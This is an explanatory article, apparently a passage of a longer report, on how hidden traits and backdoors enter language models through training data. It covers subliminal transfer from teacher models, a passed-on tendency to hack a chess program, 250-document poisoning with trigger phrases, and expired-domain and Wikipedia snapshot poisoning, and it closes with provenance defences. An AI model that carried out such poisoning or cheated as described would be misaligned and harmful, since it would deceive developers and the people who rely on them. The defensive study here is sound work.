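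That result settles an earlier dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had found the effect only with adapters, and only weakly at the lowest ranks, but they used one learning rate for every rank, and the smallest adapters need a much higher one. Nearly all of this work concerns simple preferences, so nobody knows whether a teacher's habit of overlooking faint fractures would pass to a rank-8 radiology adapter as easily as a simple preference does.

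Some more complicated behavior can pass from one model to another through training data that doesn't show it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. It had learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which reveal more than the numbers alone and are usually missing from downloaded datasets. A second version of the experiment used only the numbers, with 4.5 million sequences.

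The same researchers also passed on a tendency to cheat. Their teacher tampered with a chess program, and students trained on its numbers tried to hack the game in 58% of episodes, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for students of an ordinary teacher.

### Testing the student and identifying the teacher

A tester who suspects a particular trait can usually find it, but nobody testing a radiology adapter would think to ask about its favorite animal. Suppose the hospital did ask a student ten times, and rejected it if it answered "owl" at least four times. At the rates from the GPT-4.1 experiment, and if the answers are independent, the test would reject about 95% of students with the owl preference and 2% of the others. Passing would multiply the odds of the trait by about 0.06.

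The wording of the test also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that called the model ChatGPT. With the same system prompt, the student named the wolf in 98% of its answers. With Qwen's usual system prompt, it did so in 1%, and with no system prompt, in 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. The system prompt had in effect become an unintended trigger. The hospital should therefore test its adapter with the exact instructions its live system uses.

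Direct questions can also miss a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal, but mentioned the teacher model's animal in stories and everyday advice. They recommend testing with both direct and indirect questions.

Knowing which model wrote a dataset allows precautions that reading the data doesn't. If the dataset's page lists a Llama model as the author, the hospital can build its adapter on Qwen instead, which makes a hidden trait much less likely to pass. It can also test the Llama model directly. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the owl research published in Nature in April 2026, recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and training data as well as behavior.

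A dataset's provenance record has to be specific. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the teacher with a favorite animal and the one without were the same model with the same weights. "Written by GPT-4.1" would have been true of both datasets, so the record would have needed to include the teacher's instructions to distinguish them.

A precise record may also make the data easier to test. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number, in random order. These produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A checker could compare the number frequencies in a dataset with those in fresh output from a clean copy of the teacher, but only if the checker knew which model the teacher was.

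### 250 poisoned documents

A teacher model can pass on a trait without anyone intending it. Attackers can also plant text where developers are likely to collect it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

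One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. A plausible reason the same number worked is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken what a model learns from the poisoned ones.

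Spot checks are unlikely to find so few documents. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. If that came to 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software can search the whole collection and would easily find documents that end in gibberish, but an attacker with a subtler aim could write poisoned text that looks normal.

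The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. The hospital therefore can't rely on diluting a poisoned dataset with its own clean reports. However, Draganov and colleagues found that their attack did depend on the percentage.

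The gibberish backdoor could make a model useless in some situations, but it wouldn't steal data or hide a fracture. Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor they planted.

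Later studies have found mixed results on whether backdoors survive further training. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived later training on clean data in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and then gave the models clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people like better. The backdoor stopped working, but as with the models that learned to talk like pirates, it may still have been in the weights.

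An honest company that trains on web text could unknowingly release a backdoored model with a genuine signature and training records.

### Web pages that change after publication

An attacker can sometimes know in advance which pages a developer will collect. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could violate privacy or copyright. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was made.

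LAION-400M is a list of web addresses for about 400 million images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) reported in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the websites on such lists had since let their domain names expire, so anyone could buy those names and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. In a simulation on the researchers' own computers, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

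The researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images, without supplying any. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack, but found none.

Their remedy was to publish a hash of every image along with its address, so that the downloading software can discard any image that has changed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this. But hashes only help if the software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, and most of the programs people used to download the images ignored them.

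Checking hashes also rejects harmless images, because images on the web often change for innocent reasons. A site may resize its pictures or save them in a new format, and either changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would have discarded 62% of the images that were still available.

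A hash mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. If every poisoned image fails the check and 62% of unpoisoned ones do too, failing multiplies the odds of poisoning by only about 1.6. A match is much more useful because it rules out any change since the maintainers computed the hash. A "perceptual" hash, which tolerates small changes, would let many more unpoisoned images pass, but an attacker could design a poisoned image that passes too.

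Checking a hash can't reveal that the content was already bad when the hash was recorded. Wikipedia, for instance, publishes regular copies of all its articles, and many developers train on these instead of the live site. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict roughly when the copying process would reach a given article and vandalize it just beforehand. Editors might undo the damage within the hour, but the copy would still contain it and match its published hash. They estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia had no other defenses. They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until trusted editors had time to correct it.

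The hospital has an easier problem, because a few thousand written reports take up little space. It can keep its own copy of the dataset, record the hash, and train every version of the adapter from that copy.

### How much developers disclose

The hospital can keep good records of its own examples, but it depends on Meta for information about what went into Llama. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the public documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosing how developers trained them. Twenty-seven were open-weight releases, which people can download but with limited access to the training data and code. The other 14 came with much more of their training data and code.

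| Requirement | Open-weight releases that met it (of 27) |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 |
| Which public datasets it used | 1 |
| Share of the data from each subject area | 0 |
| Enough information to recreate the data | 0 |

The open-weight releases met an average of about 5 of the 24 requirements, which come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some developers received a zero for giving partial information that fell short of a requirement. All 14 of the more open releases provided enough information to recreate the data, so secrecy is avoidable. The index likewise found that companies were more opaque about training data than about anything else.

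Newer models aren't reliably better documented. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the later one met fewer requirements in 11 cases and more in six. Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and the proportion from each. The report on Llama 3.1 explains more about how Meta processed the data but has no equivalent list.

An adapter's page can make it easy to overlook missing information about the base model's training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which surveys models on Hugging Face, grades a derived model only on the data used to derive it. A hospital's adapter for a Meta model could therefore get full marks even though outsiders don't know what data Meta used to train that model.

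### Dataset records and bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. For the hospital's adapter, it would list the base model, the dataset, the software and any model that wrote examples, preferably with a version and hash for each. How much it establishes depends on how precise the entries are:

| Entry | What a reader can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Common Crawl" | The text came from a large public archive of web pages | Which pages the developer kept and how it edited them |
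| Hash of the dataset | Whether two adapters used the same files | Whether the files contain poison |
| Name of the teacher model | Whether teacher and student share a base | What instructions the teacher had |
| Hash of the teacher's weights and its full instructions | Which teacher to test | Traits that nobody thinks to test for |

The list also has to be complete. A supplier can leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose, and a signature doesn't reveal the omission. If the supplier also publishes the data, someone else can repeat the training and compare how the two adapters behave. This is realistic for a small adapter but not for Llama.

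Even an incomplete bill of materials can help after somebody discovers a problem. When researchers found illegal images in the dataset LAION-5B, a search could have turned up every model that listed it, if models had come with bills of materials.

The hospital should therefore record which model produced its training examples, what instructions that model was given, and which adapters the hospital trained on the examples. If that model later turns out to have a harmful trait, the hospital will know which adapters to withdraw. It will also need new examples from a different source, because adapters trained on the old ones may pick up the trait even after filtering.
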